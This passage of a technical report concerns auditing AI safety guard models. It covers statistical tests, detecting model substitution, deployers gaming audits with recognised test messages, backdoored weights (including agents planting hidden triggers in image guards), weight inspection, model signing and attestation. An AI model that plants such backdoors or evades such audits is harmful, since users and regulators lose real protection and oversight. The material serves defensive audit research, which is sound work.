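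Some disagreement between the app and the local copy is normal, because a language model that picks its words partly at random can give two verdicts on the same message. Running the local copy twice on the same messages shows how often this happens. Random disagreements should also split about evenly between the two directions. If there are 12 disagreements, the probability that the app answered a message the local copy blocked in at least 10 of them by chance is about 2%.

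The auditor and the deployer don't have to agree on what counts as a violation, since the comparison only shows whether the app behaves like the published safeguard. If the guard model returns scores, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the verdict only on messages that score between those values. To detect that change, the auditor needs messages that score about 0.55 on the local copy. Messages that score 0.99 are better for testing whether the app checks every message.

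### How many messages a test needs

Suppose the published safeguard misses 10% of violating messages and the auditor wants to know whether the app misses more. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the American standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of messages N for a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise:

N = ((z₁₋α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the published miss rate and p₁ is the higher rate the auditor wants to detect. The value z₁₋α depends on the accepted risk of accusing an honest deployer and is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. The value z₁₋β depends on the test's power (its chance of detecting a rise to p₁) and is 0.842 for a power of 80%. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the fraction is (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1, or about 8.3, and its square is about 69.

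| Rise in miss rate | Violating messages needed | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% to 20% | 69 | 79 |
| 31% to 41% | 138 | 148 |
| 1% to 2% | 793 | 893 |

The correction adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) because misses come in whole numbers but the formula treats them as continuous. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* also puts the minimum sample size for this kind of test at 50 for a rate of 10% and 500 for a rate of 1%.

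A very good safeguard is harder to audit because it rarely misses. In the first row, the published version would miss about 7 of the 69 messages, and a version with twice the miss rate would miss about 14. To see a similar difference between miss rates of 1% and 2%, the auditor must send 793 messages. Large changes are much easier to find. A test with 69 messages will almost certainly detect a higher threshold that raises the miss rate from 10% to 40%.

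The formula treats p₀ as known. This is reasonable if the auditor has the published model, because running it on thousands of labelled messages takes only computing time.

### Testing each category separately

A tester may need only a few messages to detect a dropped category. If the published safeguard misses 10% of violations in a category, the probability that it misses three independent ones in a row is 0.1³, or 0.001. Testing each of the six areas in the teen policies with three violating messages takes 18 messages. At the same miss rate, the chance that an unedited safeguard misses all three in at least one area is about 0.6%.

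The advantage of testing each category separately grows with the number of categories. Testing a policy with 46 categories, the number of policies in HaloGuard's constitution, would take 138 messages, with a 4.5% chance of a false accusation. Dropping one of 46 equally common categories raises the overall miss rate only from 10% to about 12%, so an auditor who looked only at that rate would need about 1,500 messages to detect the change.

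The three messages should differ substantially, since three rewordings of one request may all exploit the same mistake. Each should also violate only the category under test, or another rule may catch it. Miss rates vary between categories. Llama Guard 4 caught only 3.8% of the items based on the EU AI Act in Kang and colleagues' tests, so even an unaltered copy would miss three in a row about 89% of the time. The auditor can avoid this problem by using messages that the local copy reliably blocks.

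### Detecting a substituted model

Most research on comparing a service with a trusted copy is about companies that sell access to one language model and secretly run a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated this as the statistical question of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such tests work when a provider tries to evade them. The null hypothesis is that the service runs the advertised model. A dishonest provider might instead run a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, or mix in answers from another model at random. It might also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model.

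Methods that used only the text of the answers did poorly against subtle or adaptive model substitution. Asking a model what it is can't reveal its size or version, and classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing failed to detect quantised copies. Log probabilities, which show how likely each word was under the model, gave stronger evidence, but many services don't provide them. Cai and colleagues therefore discuss hardware attestation as an alternative.

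Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once and to a local copy 100 times. They rank the service's answer among the local ones by how improbable its words are under the local model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. They averaged the detection rate over every mixture, from no substituted answers to all of them:

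| What the provider did | Average detection rate |
| --- | --- |
| Added hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 86% to 90% |
| Ran a 4-bit quantised copy | 39% to 64% |
| Ran an 8-bit quantised copy | 5% to 13% |

A rate of 5% is no better than chance, because the test also flags about 5% of honest services.

*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, October 2026) showed how much such testing depends on assuming that honest services all use the same settings. Honest providers choose different levels of randomness, penalise repetition differently and add their own standing instructions. *API-TAIL* adjusted two earlier tests, including Zhu and colleagues', to tolerate these differences. Given 200 requests, neither adjusted test ever detected a service that replaced 10% of its answers.

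The paper's own method first corrects for how random the whole batch of answers looks, then counts the individual answers that remain very unlikely under the advertised model. Its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in fees per audit. In one of the other three, the substitute was the same-sized previous release of the advertised model, and the method never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

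### What carries over to guard models

These detection rates don't transfer to guard models, because the tests need passages of text and a guard model often returns only a verdict. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, so an auditor could apply the tests to it if the app revealed that text. Even a perfect test of the model's identity wouldn't be enough, because a deployer can raise the threshold while still running the advertised weights.

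The test by Zhu and colleagues works only on models with open weights. Published guard models meet this condition, which gives their auditors an initial advantage.

The results on mixtures partly carry over. A safeguard that checks a random two-thirds of messages resembles a service that replaces a third of its answers. Its miss rate could rise from 10% to 40%, but a higher threshold might cause the same rise. The auditor can tell these apart by sending an obvious violation ten times. A safeguard with a raised threshold should still block it every time, while one that checks two-thirds of messages has less than a 2% chance of blocking all ten. If the app checks only the first message in each conversation, the auditor will find this only by sending violations after the first message.

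### Refusals by the main model

If the guard model lets a dangerous request through, the chatbot behind it may still refuse, and the user may not be able to tell which of the two refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, could tell because they ran the systems themselves and counted the responses containing the fixed text that appears when a guard blocks a request. They put two different guards in front of the same chatbot and sent each system 100 harmful requests. One system refused all 100, and 99 of those refusals came from the guard. The other refused 91, all of which came from the chatbot.

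A deployer could therefore switch the guard off, and the chatbot would still refuse most of an auditor's test messages. Casper and colleagues describe switching it off as trivial for anyone who runs the model. The chatbot's own refusals also make smaller edits harder to detect. If the chatbot refuses 90% of the violations that reach it and the guard's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the share of violations that get an answer rises only from 1% to 2%. The auditor then needs 793 messages to detect the change, instead of the 69 that would be enough if the chatbot refused none.

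The auditor can get around some of this by choosing messages that the policy forbids but an ordinary chatbot would answer. OpenAI's teen policies cover romantic roleplay, for example, and many chatbots will write a mild romantic scene if no guard stops them. If the chatbot has open weights, the auditor can run it without a guard and keep only the messages it answers.

A tester might also be able to tell where a refusal came from by its wording or speed. But McKenzie and colleagues advise deployers to make all refusals look alike, which makes the safeguard harder to audit as well as to attack.

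### Innocent differences

A real difference between an app and the local copy can have an innocent cause. Zhu and colleagues found that one commercial service left out the space at the start of each answer. A test that compared the text character by character flagged the service every time, but only 21% of the time after the researchers restored the space. *AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests wrongly flagged honest providers for substitution because of standing instructions the providers had added. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and flagged 14 because of differences in quantisation and low-level software.

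An auditor of guard models can reduce these false accusations by running the local copy under several plausible settings and accusing the deployer only if the app differs from all of them. As with API-TAIL's adjustment of the earlier tests, this makes real edits harder to detect. Testing many products also leads to false accusations. If each test has a 5% risk of a false accusation, an auditor who tests 20 unedited apps will wrongly accuse one on average. Repeating the test with new messages before accusing anyone cuts the risk for each app to about one in 400, if the false results are due only to chance.

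Updates are harder to allow for. A deployer may adjust its policy or install a new version of the guard model halfway through a test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. By sending a small set of messages every week, the auditor could work out roughly when a change happened and ask the deployer about it. The deployer may have a good reason for the change, which the test alone can't show.

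### When the deployer recognises the auditor

A deployer who knows which messages come from an auditor can apply the published safeguard to those and a weaker one to everything else. Something similar happened with Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements that Japanese regulators searched to see how well the company was handling scams. According to internal documents described by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The deletions removed some real scams, but they also made the searches an unreliable measure of how many remained.

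A deployer may be able to pass an audit by altering very few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that, in an audit of whether a model treats two groups equally, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing 2 of 400 answers. In the 69-message test above, a safeguard with a 20% miss rate would miss about 14 messages. The auditor would need at least 11 misses to conclude that the safeguard had become worse, so the deployer could pass by blocking four of the messages it would have missed.

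One defence is to include canaries, which are messages whose honest answer the auditor already knows, perhaps from an ordinary account. If the deployer alters m of n answers, and q is the probability that the deployer can't recognise a given canary, then k canaries reveal the manipulation with this probability:

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − q · m/n)ᵏ

With four altered answers out of 69 and ten canaries that the deployer can't recognise, the probability of detection is 45%. If the deployer recognises half of the canaries, the probability falls to about 25%. The formula also assumes that a changed answer proves manipulation, although an update or random variation could change an answer too.

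Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer a much larger set of questions and using a cryptographic method to retrieve only some of the answers, without revealing which. The provider then has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, so canaries are more likely to expose the cheating. This works only if a regulator can require the provider to take part. The provider also still knows an audit is under way, so it could run the published safeguard for the whole set and switch back afterwards.

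### Ordinary accounts and logs

Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts keep a deployer from changing the safeguard's behavior for the test, if the deployer can't identify them. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited services that resell access to well-known models. They did not contact the sellers, because doing so could have changed how the services behaved. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Spreading messages out also helps, because a platform can manipulate its answers more easily when it sees every question before answering any (*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, 2025).

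Unlike ordinary prompts, messages that break a safety policy are hard to disguise as normal use. If a service closes an account after 20 blocked messages, the 69-message test needs at least four accounts and the 793-message test about 40. A group of accounts like that looks much like an attack, so the deployer may, in good faith, apply stricter checks to them. The auditor will then measure a lower miss rate than other users experience. For the teen policies, the auditor also needs accounts that the app treats as belonging to teenagers.

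With access to the logs, the auditor could learn things that test messages can't show, such as how many real messages the guard model checked and what the app did with each verdict. To check the logs, the auditor can send unannounced test messages and ask for their entries after the tests are over. If the log records a block for a message that the app answered, the log is wrong.

Logs contain users' private messages, which the auditor may not be allowed to read. In *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft project, Faulkner and Akpinar (2026) train a separate model on labelled examples that people may read, then use it to estimate whether a guard's decisions on private messages are correct. They tested this on 13 datasets, leaving one out of training each time. Such estimates could reveal a rising miss rate without exposing the messages, though the separate model's mistakes would make them less accurate.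 Also, because the deployer writes the log, a recorded score of 0.55 doesn't prove that the published weights produced it.

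## Tampered copies and signed records of origin

A deployer can unknowingly run a weakened safeguard if someone altered the model before it arrived. Suppose the homework app starts letting pupils upload photos and uses Google's ShieldGemma 2 to screen them. Google publishes the weights on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can share models. The full model needs more memory than the app's server has, so its engineer downloads a quantised copy that a volunteer made. A contractor fine-tunes this copy on school photos and sends it back, and the engineer loads it on the server.

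Someone could alter the weights at any step. An employee of the publisher could do it before release. An attacker could upload an altered copy to the hub under a name that looks like Google's, which *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists as one route of attack. The volunteer could alter the model while converting it. The contractor could alter it while fine-tuning it, or could use training examples that someone else had poisoned, as *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) points out. An insider or intruder at the app could replace the file on the server.

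The engineer can compare the download's hash with Google's only if the file should be identical to Google's. Quantising a model changes almost all of its numbers, so even an honest converted copy has a different hash. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, note that people who run open models often use a quantised, fine-tuned or merged copy instead of the original release. The engineer could repeat the volunteer's conversion and compare the results, but would need the same software versions and settings. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because training on graphics cards often gives slightly different numbers each time.

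### The XZ Utils backdoor

Similarly, the software package a user installs can differ from the source code they can inspect. In 2024 an attacker exploited this to put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems.

XZ's developers kept the source code in a public Git repository, a database that records every change. But Linux distributions such as Debian built XZ from release packages, which also contain scripts that a developer's computer generates when making the package. Most of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the line that activated it was only in the packages. When a distribution built XZ, this line extracted the hidden code and added it to the finished program, where it interfered with SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a computer remotely. SSH doesn't use XZ directly, but several distributions had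 modified SSH to use another component that does.

Freund (2024) reported the attack on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Freund, who was not a security researcher, had noticed that failed SSH logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting errors in XZ. By then, the backdoored versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of the distributions.

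A careful reviewer would probably have missed the XZ backdoor. In the audit *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, the Debian developer Kekalainen concludes that nobody could have found it with reasonable effort by comparing the package with the repository. A compression program needs odd-looking test files, and release packages normally contain a lot of generated code. In a later, clean version of XZ, one generated script alone runs to 26,434 lines. The only clue in the malicious script was a version number that was much too high.

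Signatures didn't help either. According to *xz backdoor*, an account by the original maintainer, Larhzu, a co-maintainer known as Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored packages. Anyone who checked would have found a valid signature from someone authorized to make releases. Jia Tan had worked to gain that authority. A year before the discovery, Larhzu had approved a change that made Jia Tan the contact for Google's automated testing of XZ.

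Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May 2026 that new packages can no longer move towards a release if an independent rebuild gives a different program. This check detects tampering with the finished program, but it would not have caught the XZ backdoor, because both builds would have started from the same altered package and contained the backdoor.

Closing that gap requires checking the package against the repository. Debian offers a service in which a developer signs a version in Git, and the service checks the signature and makes the source package directly from that version, so the package matches the repository. Developers can still upload packages in other ways, and by Kekalainen's count about 7% of Debian's source packages aren't on its Git server.

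A third approach is to rebuild existing release packages from Git and check whether the results match the originals. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) reports that this worked for five releases that the project's founder had prepared carefully. It failed for XZ 5.8.1 because the founder couldn't recreate the software environment that XZ's maintainer had used to make the package. The homework app's engineer would have the same trouble repeating a stranger's conversion of ShieldGemma 2.

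Timing may also fail to reveal a backdoor in a guard model's weights. The XZ backdoor was discovered because the extra code it ran took time. A guard model does the same number of multiplications whatever its weights are, so an altered copy can be exactly as fast as the original.

### Altered image guards

In November 2026, Dabholkar and colleagues showed how little it takes to put a backdoor into a guard model. They had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edit the weights of three released image guard models: LlavaGuard-0.5B, QwenGuard-1.2-3B and ShieldGemma 2. The edited models were meant to classify any image as safe if it carried a secret signal too faint for a person to see, and otherwise to behave as before.

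Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six runs, and the other five succeeded. On three benchmarks, the signal flipped 93% to 100% of the verdicts that would otherwise have been "unsafe". Each successful run cost about $10 to $29 in model fees and changed at most 0.023% of the weights.

The edits hardly changed ShieldGemma 2's ordinary accuracy. The model scored 0.67 on one benchmark before the edits, and the two altered versions scored 0.68 and 0.67. An outside auditor who used ordinary photos to compare the homework app with a local copy of the published model would therefore find almost nothing wrong. To detect the tampering, the auditor would have to send a photo containing the signal, which only the attacker knows.

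A deployer's own changes might not remove the backdoor. The signal still worked at least 95% of the time under safety policies that the agents had not seen while editing, so rewriting the policy is unlikely to help. After quantisation, one altered version of ShieldGemma 2 kept a fully working backdoor at both levels of precision tested. In the other guard models, quantisation disabled the backdoor but usually broke the guard model too.

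Dabholkar and colleagues also tested a defence in which an AI inspector with read-only access to a model's weights judged whether someone had edited them. The inspector could not run the model, compare it with the original or look at any images. It flagged every altered model and none of the unaltered ones.

The edits stood out because they were concentrated in a few places. In a clean model, the sizes of the weights change smoothly from layer to layer, while the altered models had abrupt outliers. Some of the altered weights also pushed the output directly towards the word "Safe" and away from "Unsafe". Clean models contain some unusually large weights too, but the inspector checked whether these served a normal purpose before deciding, which may be why it raised no false alarms.

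This kind of inspection would suit the homework app because the inspector didn't need a matching original or any idea what the signal might be. The engineer has neither, only a converted and fine-tuned copy. The inspection also catches the problem before the model screens any photos.

The evidence comes from only seven altered models, two of which were document readers rather than guard models. All seven were detected, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the true detection rate could be as low as 65%. Dabholkar and colleagues don't give the number of clean models. If they used only the five originals, the false alarm rate could be as high as 45%. The editing agents also weren't told to hide their work from an inspector, as a real attacker might.

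### What other inspectors found

Other studies from November 2026 tested more models, though these were general language models and not guard models. Zeng and colleagues, all of them at Microsoft, gave two AI auditors 114 models with a backdoor and 103 unedited public ones. The auditors could run each model as well as read its weights, and had up to two hours for each:

| Auditor | Models | Called edited | Called clean | No decision |
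| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 2% | 93% | 5% |

GPT-6 Astra rarely flagged an unedited model as edited, but it never judged one clean, so the engineer couldn't use it to confirm that a download was fine. Claude Opus 5.5 did judge some models clean, including 41% of the edited ones. If 1% of the models on a hub had such a backdoor, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 would only lower a model's risk to about 0.4%.

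Zeng and colleagues then combined five measurements of the weights into an automatic detector. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. Those rates are good for a laboratory test, but at the same rates, a hub that scanned 10,000 models, ten of them altered, would flag about nine of the ten and some 970 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to examine more than 100 flagged models for each real backdoor. Zeng and colleagues also trained and tested the detector on models edited with the same technique, so it may do worse on models edited in other ways.

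*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that had a worse problem with harmless models. It correctly labelled four of five altered models "backdoored", but rated the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean ones. The label "suspicious" therefore carried almost no information.

Bulut's method is for deployers who have a fine-tuned copy of a model, where the weights are supposed to differ from the original. A script compares the copy with a trusted base model and writes a one-page summary of the words most affected by the changes. An AI reviewer reads this summary alongside a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and looks for anything the statement doesn't cover.

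Bulut tried this on a small model that writes code. The backdoor made the code contact a different web address when a secret phrase appeared. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 altered copies and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the statement said the new address was intended, the reviewer flagged one of the same 47. For the homework app, the contractor's statement might be "fewer false alarms on swimming lessons", and any other security-relevant change would need an explanation.

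The method found none of the 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and none of 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model without replacing its weights. A check that used less compute worked better. It ran the base model and the altered copy on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that had become more likely. With this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 altered copies and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut also couldn't show that the reviewer did better than a simple script given the same summary of the weights. ShieldGemma 2 is about 15 times the size of the model in the main experiment, so these rates may not hold for it.

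Inspectors may depend heavily on their tools. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could tell harmless adapters from backdoored ones by reading their weights, without writing code to analyse them. It chose correctly 13 times out of 32 at one reasoning setting and 17 out of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing.

None of these results covers attackers who know the inspection method and work around it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests two kinds of such attacker. Its method compares a fine-tuned model with its trusted base and a few clean fine-tuned versions, then tries to name a word from the secret phrase that triggers the backdoor. The method succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in small models, but on 0 of 16 from the first kind of attacker and 0 of 2 from the second. The second kind of attacker's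 backdoors still worked every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

Khilar cites proofs that, for certain types of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. The proofs are less informative about attackers who can only poison training data, and the agents in Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments left obvious traces. But inspection can't guarantee that a model is clean, so it also matters who made the file.

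### How model signing works

Model signing lets a downloader check that a file came unchanged from a particular publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a project that provides free tools for it. These can use Sigstore, a public signing service that many software projects already rely on. If Google signed ShieldGemma 2 this way, there would be four steps:

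1. Google's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights and the settings files, and puts the names and hashes in a list.
2. Google signs the list. With Sigstore, an employee logs in to an ordinary company account, and the service issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. Google then has no permanent key for a thief to steal.
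3. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The log's operators can add entries, but can't remove or change old ones without outsiders being able to notice.
4. Before loading the model, the engineer's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. It also checks the signature, the log entry and the signer's identity.

The engineer has to know which identity to expect, because an attacker who uploads an altered model under a look-alike name can sign it with a look-alike account, and the signature will be valid. Kekalainen similarly notes that a valid signature on a Debian package shows only that some key signed the content, and the user must find out separately whose key it is.

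The public log helps if someone breaks into Google's account and signs an altered model. Google can search the log for signatures in its name and find any it didn't make. This works only if Google looks, and downloaders may have installed the altered model before it does.

How much a signature from Google would protect the homework app depends on where the attack happens:

| Where someone alters the model | Would checking Google's signature reveal it? |
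| --- | --- |
| At Google, before signing | No |
| On the hub, after signing | Yes |
| In a copy with a look-alike name | Yes, if the engineer checks the signer's identity |
| During conversion or fine-tuning | No, because honest copies fail the check too |
| On the app's server | Only if the server checks again when loading the file |

Each person who converts or fine-tunes a model can sign the new version along with a statement of what they started from. Zeng and colleagues describe signed manifests that record a model's origin, earlier versions and fine-tuning steps. C2PA, one standard for these manifests, began as a way to authenticate photos and other media and now also covers models. The engineer could then see that the volunteer claims to have quantised Google's release and that the contractor claims to have fine-tuned the volunteer's copy. The signatures don't prove these claims,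 but they narrow down who could have added a backdoor if one is later found.

The engineer can infer little from a missing signature unless most publishers sign their models. If nine in ten legitimate models on a hub are unsigned, an attacker can leave the altered copy unsigned without making it stand out. Zeng and colleagues advise hubs to show users, before they download a model, where it came from and whether anyone has audited it. They also warn users not to treat a model's popularity as evidence that it is safe.

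Signing would not have stopped the XZ attack. Jia Tan's packages would have passed all four steps, and the public log would have accurately recorded that Jia Tan signed them. Zeng and colleagues state that provenance shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the file is safe. Tanveer likewise distinguishes authenticating a model's source from establishing how the model behaves.

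### Linked records for policy text

OpenAI could sign its teen safety policies the way models are signed, so that deployers could check that their copies were unaltered. But OpenAI invites deployers to adapt the policies, and the signature would no longer match after even a minor edit. To show how its policy has changed, a deployer needs a record of the edits.

In a linked record, each entry contains the new text, the editor's name, the reason for the change and test results from before and after it. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry. Suppose the homework app's policy begins with one sentence, and an employee later changes two words. The test uses 200 messages about dangerous stunts and 500 harmless ones. All of the figures are invented, and the hashes, which would really be much longer, are too:

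| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous entry's hash | None | 7c1e |
| Text | "Block challenges that could cause serious injury." | "Block challenges that have caused serious injury." |
| Editor | Ana | Ben |
| Reason | First version | Too many sports questions blocked |
| Violations missed before | No policy | 20 of 200 |
| Violations missed after | 20 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Harmless messages flagged before | No policy | 15 of 500 |
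| Harmless messages flagged after | 15 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| This entry's hash | 7c1e | e09b |

Ben's reason is true, since false alarms fell from 3% to 1%. But the record also shows that the miss rate rose from 10% to 35%, which a parent or regulator would want to know. Someone has to measure what each edit does, because the wording alone doesn't reveal the size of the effect. Song and colleagues' tests of image guards showed that a guard model may barely respond to a changed policy.

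Suppose that a pupil is hurt copying a new stunt, and a manager wants it to look as if the policy had always used the narrower wording. The manager changes the text in entry 1. The entry's hash changes from 7c1e to, say, 52fa, but entry 2 still gives the previous hash as 7c1e, so anyone who checks will see the mismatch. The manager can change entry 2 to match, but then entry 2's hash is no longer e09b.

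This protects the record only if somebody outside the company knows that the latest hash was e09b. Otherwise, the manager can recompute every entry in seconds and produce a false history with no mismatches. The app could prevent this by sending each new hash to a public log like the one Sigstore uses. A company that doesn't want attackers to study its rules could publish only the hashes and show the full text to a regulator, who could confirm that it was the text the company had recorded at the time.

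The test results are easier to fake than the history. If Ben had tested the new sentence only on stunts that had already put people in hospital, the miss rate would have stayed at 10%. Each entry should therefore identify the test messages and the version of the guard model. Because the model is public, an auditor with access to the messages could repeat Ben's test or add new stunts to it.

Git already provides much of what a linked policy record needs. Every saved change in a Git repository includes the previous change's hash, the author's name and usually a short explanation. OpenAI has kept its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, in a public Git repository since 2025. Anyone can compare two versions sentence by sentence and see when the wording changed. The comparison doesn't show how much a new sentence altered the models' answers, so a linked policy record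 would also include test results.

Whoever controls a Git repository can also rewrite its history, and may have good reasons to. After the XZ attack, Larhzu deleted two harmless changes by Jia Tan from the history of a related project. The maintainers considered removing the malicious files from XZ's own history too, but decided to leave it intact. Such records can also name the wrong person. When GitHub, which hosted the project, closed all the proposed changes to XZ, it recorded Larhzu as having closed them. A digital signature from each editor would make false names much harder to introduce, by mistake or on purpose.

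Even an accurate record, signed by every editor and logged in public, describes only the policy the company says it uses. The homework app could record entry 1, never add entry 2, and run Ben's wording on its server anyway. xAI's published prompts did not match the ones in use, even though no one had altered the published history. An outsider would need evidence from the server itself to rule out such a mismatch.

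## Proving which safeguard ran

An auditor who wants to know which rules the homework app applied needs evidence that the app's staff could not have made up. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can supply some. The hardware isolates this part of a computer from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. If the hardware works as intended, the operator can't secretly alter a program after starting it in a TEE. Phones use TEEs to protect keys and fingerprint checks, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and people elsewhere can check the signature.

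### How remote attestation works

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use remote attestation to show that a response passed through a particular guard. If the homework app adopted their system, it would work like this:

1. The deployer publishes the code of a program, f, that contains the guard and applies it to everything that enters or leaves the chatbot.
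2. The deployer loads f into a TEE, and the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement m.
3. The deployer loads its private chatbot, which the hardware doesn't measure.
4. A pupil sends a message x, and f runs the chatbot and the guard to produce a response r.
5. f computes one hash from the message and the response together, d = Hash(x, r).
6. The hardware signs a document containing m and d with a key that the deployer can't read.
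7. Someone acting for the pupil checks the signature with the hardware maker's or cloud company's public certificate, computes m again from the published code, and computes d again from x and r.

If the deployer had changed a line of the guard, m wouldn't match, and if it had shown the pupil a different response, d wouldn't match. The instructions given to the chatbot can stay secret, because the pupil only needs to know that the chatbot's answers had to go through f.

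Few pupils would check a signature. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) follows an internet standard that separates the verifier, which examines the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. A school could be the relying party and pay a specialist firm as the verifier, but it would then have to trust the firm too.

### Where the policy and the threshold must sit

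The measurement m covers only what the hardware hashes when the program starts. The measurements that Amazon Web Services lists for its TEEs, called Nitro Enclaves, include hashes of the image file (the package that contains the whole program), the operating system kernel and the application. If the homework app's threshold is in the image file, changing it from 0.5 to 0.6 changes m, but if f reads the threshold from an outside settings file after it starts, the deployer can change it every hour without changing m.

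Putting the policy and the threshold in the image file is simple, but every corrected typo then produces a new m, and the verifier has to learn which values are legitimate. Alternatively, f could add the settings to the hash it computes for each response:

d = Hash(policy, threshold, x, r)

The measurement then stays the same when the policy changes, and each proof is tied to the exact policy in force. The other editable parts of a safeguard need similar care:

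| Part | How a deployer could keep it out of the proof | How f could include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Load a different file after f starts | Hash the file on loading and add the hash to d |
| Policy, category list and threshold | Read them from outside | Keep them in the image file or add them to d |
| Surrounding code | Send only some messages to f | Handle every message inside f |
| Handling of the verdict | Let an ordinary server decide whether to block | Block inside f and attest to the final response |

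The weights usually have to be loaded into the enclave after the program starts. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attestable Audits* that files stored in a Nitro Enclave's image can take up several times their own size in memory, so the team transfers large files after startup.

A hash of the policy is little use to a school that can't see its text. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues describe a similar problem with the policies that control which software a protected server may run. An existing verifier reports only a hash of such a policy, so they wrote a component that lists what the policy permits.

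The verifier also has to compare m with the expected value every time, because checking the signature isn't enough. An operator can start a Nitro Enclave in debug mode, and AWS warns that its attestations then contain zeros in place of the measurements.

### A working version and its costs

Jin and colleagues were concerned about developers who claim to run a public guard but skip, misconfigure or alter it. They built their system for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can use software tools and talk to strangers on its owner's behalf. They ran the system in a Nitro Enclave and tried two guards, Llama Guard 3 and a fact checker called Loki, which looks up an answer's claims on the web.

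The checks caught every change in tests that altered a line of the guard's code (10 trials), a random byte of the signed document (100 trials) or the response (100 trials). This is good evidence that the software works, but the tests covered only the kinds of tampering that attestation is designed to catch.

The TEE made everything slower, mainly because data has to pass through extra encryption and network steps:

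| Task | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing a response to a chat message | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing a response to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 ms, and checking one took 5 ms. Most users of a chatbot would hardly notice the difference.

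The enclave's server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. Over 30 days, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The enclave needs the larger machine because all of its software has to fit in memory. The ratio would be lower for a company that already needs a big server. When Schnabl and colleagues ran a language model on the same number of processor cores with and without an enclave, the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much per word.

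Llama Guard 3 made many mistakes in Jin and colleagues' test. Its F1 score on unsafe content was only 0.56, from this formula:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Llama Guard 3's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 0.59, and its recall (the share of unsafe items it caught) was 0.54. For every 100 unsafe items, it missed 46 and wrongly flagged about 38 safe ones. F1 falls sharply if either figure is low, so a guard can't score well by flagging everything or only the most obvious cases. Some misses may be policy gaps, because the people who labelled the test data didn't use Llama Guard's categories. But in a service with this miss rate, nearly half of the unsafe items would get through with valid proof that the guard had checked them.

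### What a valid proof leaves open

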